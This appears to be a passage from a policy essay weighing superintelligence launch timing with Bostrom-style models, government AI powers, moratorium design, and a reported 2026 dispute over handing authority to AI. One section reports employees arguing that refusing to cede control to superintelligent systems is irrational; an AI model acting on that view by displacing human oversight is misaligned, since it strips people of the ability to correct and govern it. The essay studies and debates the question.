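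The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below 97%. Much of this comes from the assumption about medicine. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

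The next version allows waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe continuously at a rate *r*. Waiting reduces that risk, but some people die before the launch. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and P* is about 19%. Someone who starts at a risk of 20% should therefore wait only eight months. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times, with P* in the last column.

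| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Launch at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

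A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, at a rate of 70% a year for about four months afterward, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months, and if it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best choice in both cases would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

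When safety tests are available, the best launch time depends on their results. In one scenario, launching only when test results were good enough lengthened the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, with slightly more risk. This is a good argument for deciding when to end a pause based on evidence instead of setting a fixed date.

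The short waits depend mainly on leaving out future generations. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse timing from their perspective too but set that analysis aside. His 2003 paper argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching with the dangers humanity faces while waiting, and finds that it could be rational to launch at a risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, so a developer given better safety techniques might use them to launch sooner.

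The same formula gives very different results depending on whose lives count. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year and that superintelligence would remove it. If we replace m₀ with 0.001 and m₁ with zero, and research still cuts the risk by 10% a year, P* falls from 19% to 0.9%. For a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to 29 years.

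Someone who gives future generations any serious weight should therefore wait much longer than Bostrom's tables suggest. Waiting would still harm people alive today, some more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Better medicine would reduce this harm. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but funding medical research to achieve it looks like one of the better ways to make a long wait acceptable.

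### A state with more power

Radical optionality would make governments better at controlling AI, and critics may worry about what else governments would control. Winter and Bullock discuss two versions of this worry, that officials with strong tools may use them too early and that a government may use them to entrench itself and punish its opponents.

Winter and Bullock answer the first objection by saying that elected legislatures should oversee the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose provide knowledge rather than powers to command anyone. They largely accept the second objection, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In a real emergency, the public might want the government to be able to exclude a company from military supply chains or force it to change a model. But Winter and Bullock think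 the government was abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for a position it took in a contract negotiation.

Winter and Bullock suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. A human soldier or tax inspector can refuse such orders, so the law might restore a protection that automation removes. But a government that controls the training of its systems might also control what they treat as illegal, so someone outside the government would have to test them.

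Knowledge and power are also harder to separate than their reply suggests, because an office that knows which unreleased model is best at breaking into computers also knows which one to seize. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads a policy team at OpenAI, has argued that private bodies should do at least as much of the governing as the state. Winter and Bullock answer that even Ball's scheme needs a competent public office to license those bodies. That seems right, and it allows a compromise in which several independent testers examine models and the state office checks the testers.

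### Measures that come too late or stay too long

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption can also support an argument against their position. If a government needs years to build capacity and transformative AI arrives before it has finished, starting with light measures will have left too little time for strong ones. They concede that preparation may at some point stop being enough. Ball told Rob Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public reacts first and the state follows. Reacting in this way works if society can recover from the first disaster.

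Strong measures have the opposite fault, because a short moratorium might turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. It could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, since the people in charge may always be neither very old nor very ill, and such people gain by waiting a few more decades. Their successors will then be in the same position. During the pause, chips and algorithms may also keep improving, so that AI capabilities jump when it ends.

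A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *h* be the chance that strong rules turn out to be necessary, *l* the chance that they come too late if a government only prepares, and *A* the damage if they do. Let *k* be the chance that strong rules adopted now become stuck although nobody needs them, and *B* the cost of that. Ignoring other costs, strong rules are better now if

h × l × A > (1 − h) × k × B.

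With invented values of 10% for *h*, 50% for *l* and 80% for *k*, the damage has to be more than 14 times as bad as being stuck to justify early rules. An expiry date that reduces *k* to 30% lowers that threshold to about 5, while better preparation that reduces *l* to 20% raises it to 36. So people who want strong rules soon have reason to make them easy to end, and people who want to hold off have reason to prepare faster.

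Winter and Bullock also argued in April 2026 that strong measures, such as a treaty against frontier AI, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That judgement looks less secure now. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how several leading AI executives had agreed by September on the need for a coordinated slowdown, although others resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published the most detailed plan. It includes giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, with offices, badges and laptops, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to do. Amodei also calls for cooperation with authoritarian governments, which he admits will be difficult. Giving evaluators this access is a light measure that would make a strong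 one quicker to apply, because a government cannot use evidence to decide when to end a pause until someone is in a position to collect it.

### The dispute of November 2026

A dispute between AI companies has since raised the question of which decisions people should keep for themselves. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. These employees mainly argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to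 undermine human oversight.

Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A 2024 essay by Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

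Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between AI governing a society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei might slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job disruption and to keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own. He did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), and Axios stood by its report.

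Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). Ball told Axios that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) says that posts on his team's blog are not OpenAI's positions. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", although he has backed technology to help human brains keep up.

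None of these executives says that AI should govern, and their companies all sell products that take over more work. The practical disagreement is about which tasks to hand over and on what terms, and the executives have said little about this publicly. Amodei's distinction is useful at the extremes, but allocating an economy's resources could be described as either a task or government.

Handing decisions to AI in many small steps could also have the same result as handing them over all at once. Suppose a city lets AI systems drive its ambulances, then route them, then decide which patients they collect first. Each step saves lives and is easy to reverse at first. But the city's dependence grows, as it could with the ministry's service, until the council has the legal power to take the job back but no dispatchers who could do it. Castro reports a similar worry from the historian Yuval Noah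 Harari, who fears that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

Refusing to delegate anything to AI systems would close options too, including those of patients who would die without the AI dispatch system. The city could let the system dispatch ambulances and still keep trained dispatchers, run a shift without the system every month, and require a vote to renew the arrangement. These safeguards would cost money, and perhaps a few patients would die during the drills. Amodei's limit on AI systems that build their successors deserves more weight than most, because such systems could leave people less time to notice that they are losing other options.

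### Questions for any proposal

Anyone who claims that a proposal preserves options should be able to answer the following:

1. *Who will be able to do what?* "Human agency" is too vague to check. "Parliament can switch off the dispatch system within a day" is not.
2. *Whose options does it close?* The answer should include people abroad, people who are ill now, and people not yet born, since the best length of a pause can change from months to decades depending on who counts.
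3. *Who will hold the option, and what will tempt them?* A power that would be dangerous in the hands of the next government needs limits before this one creates it.
4. *What happens if a rival goes ahead anyway?* A proposal that works only if everyone cooperates needs a way to verify that they do, and a fallback.
5. *Will it take effect in time?* The plan needs a lead time, and a reason to expect that much warning.
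6. *How does it end?* Somebody should be able to name the evidence or the vote that would end a pause, a moratorium or an emergency power, and say who would lose by ending it. If those people also decide whether it ends, it should count as permanent.
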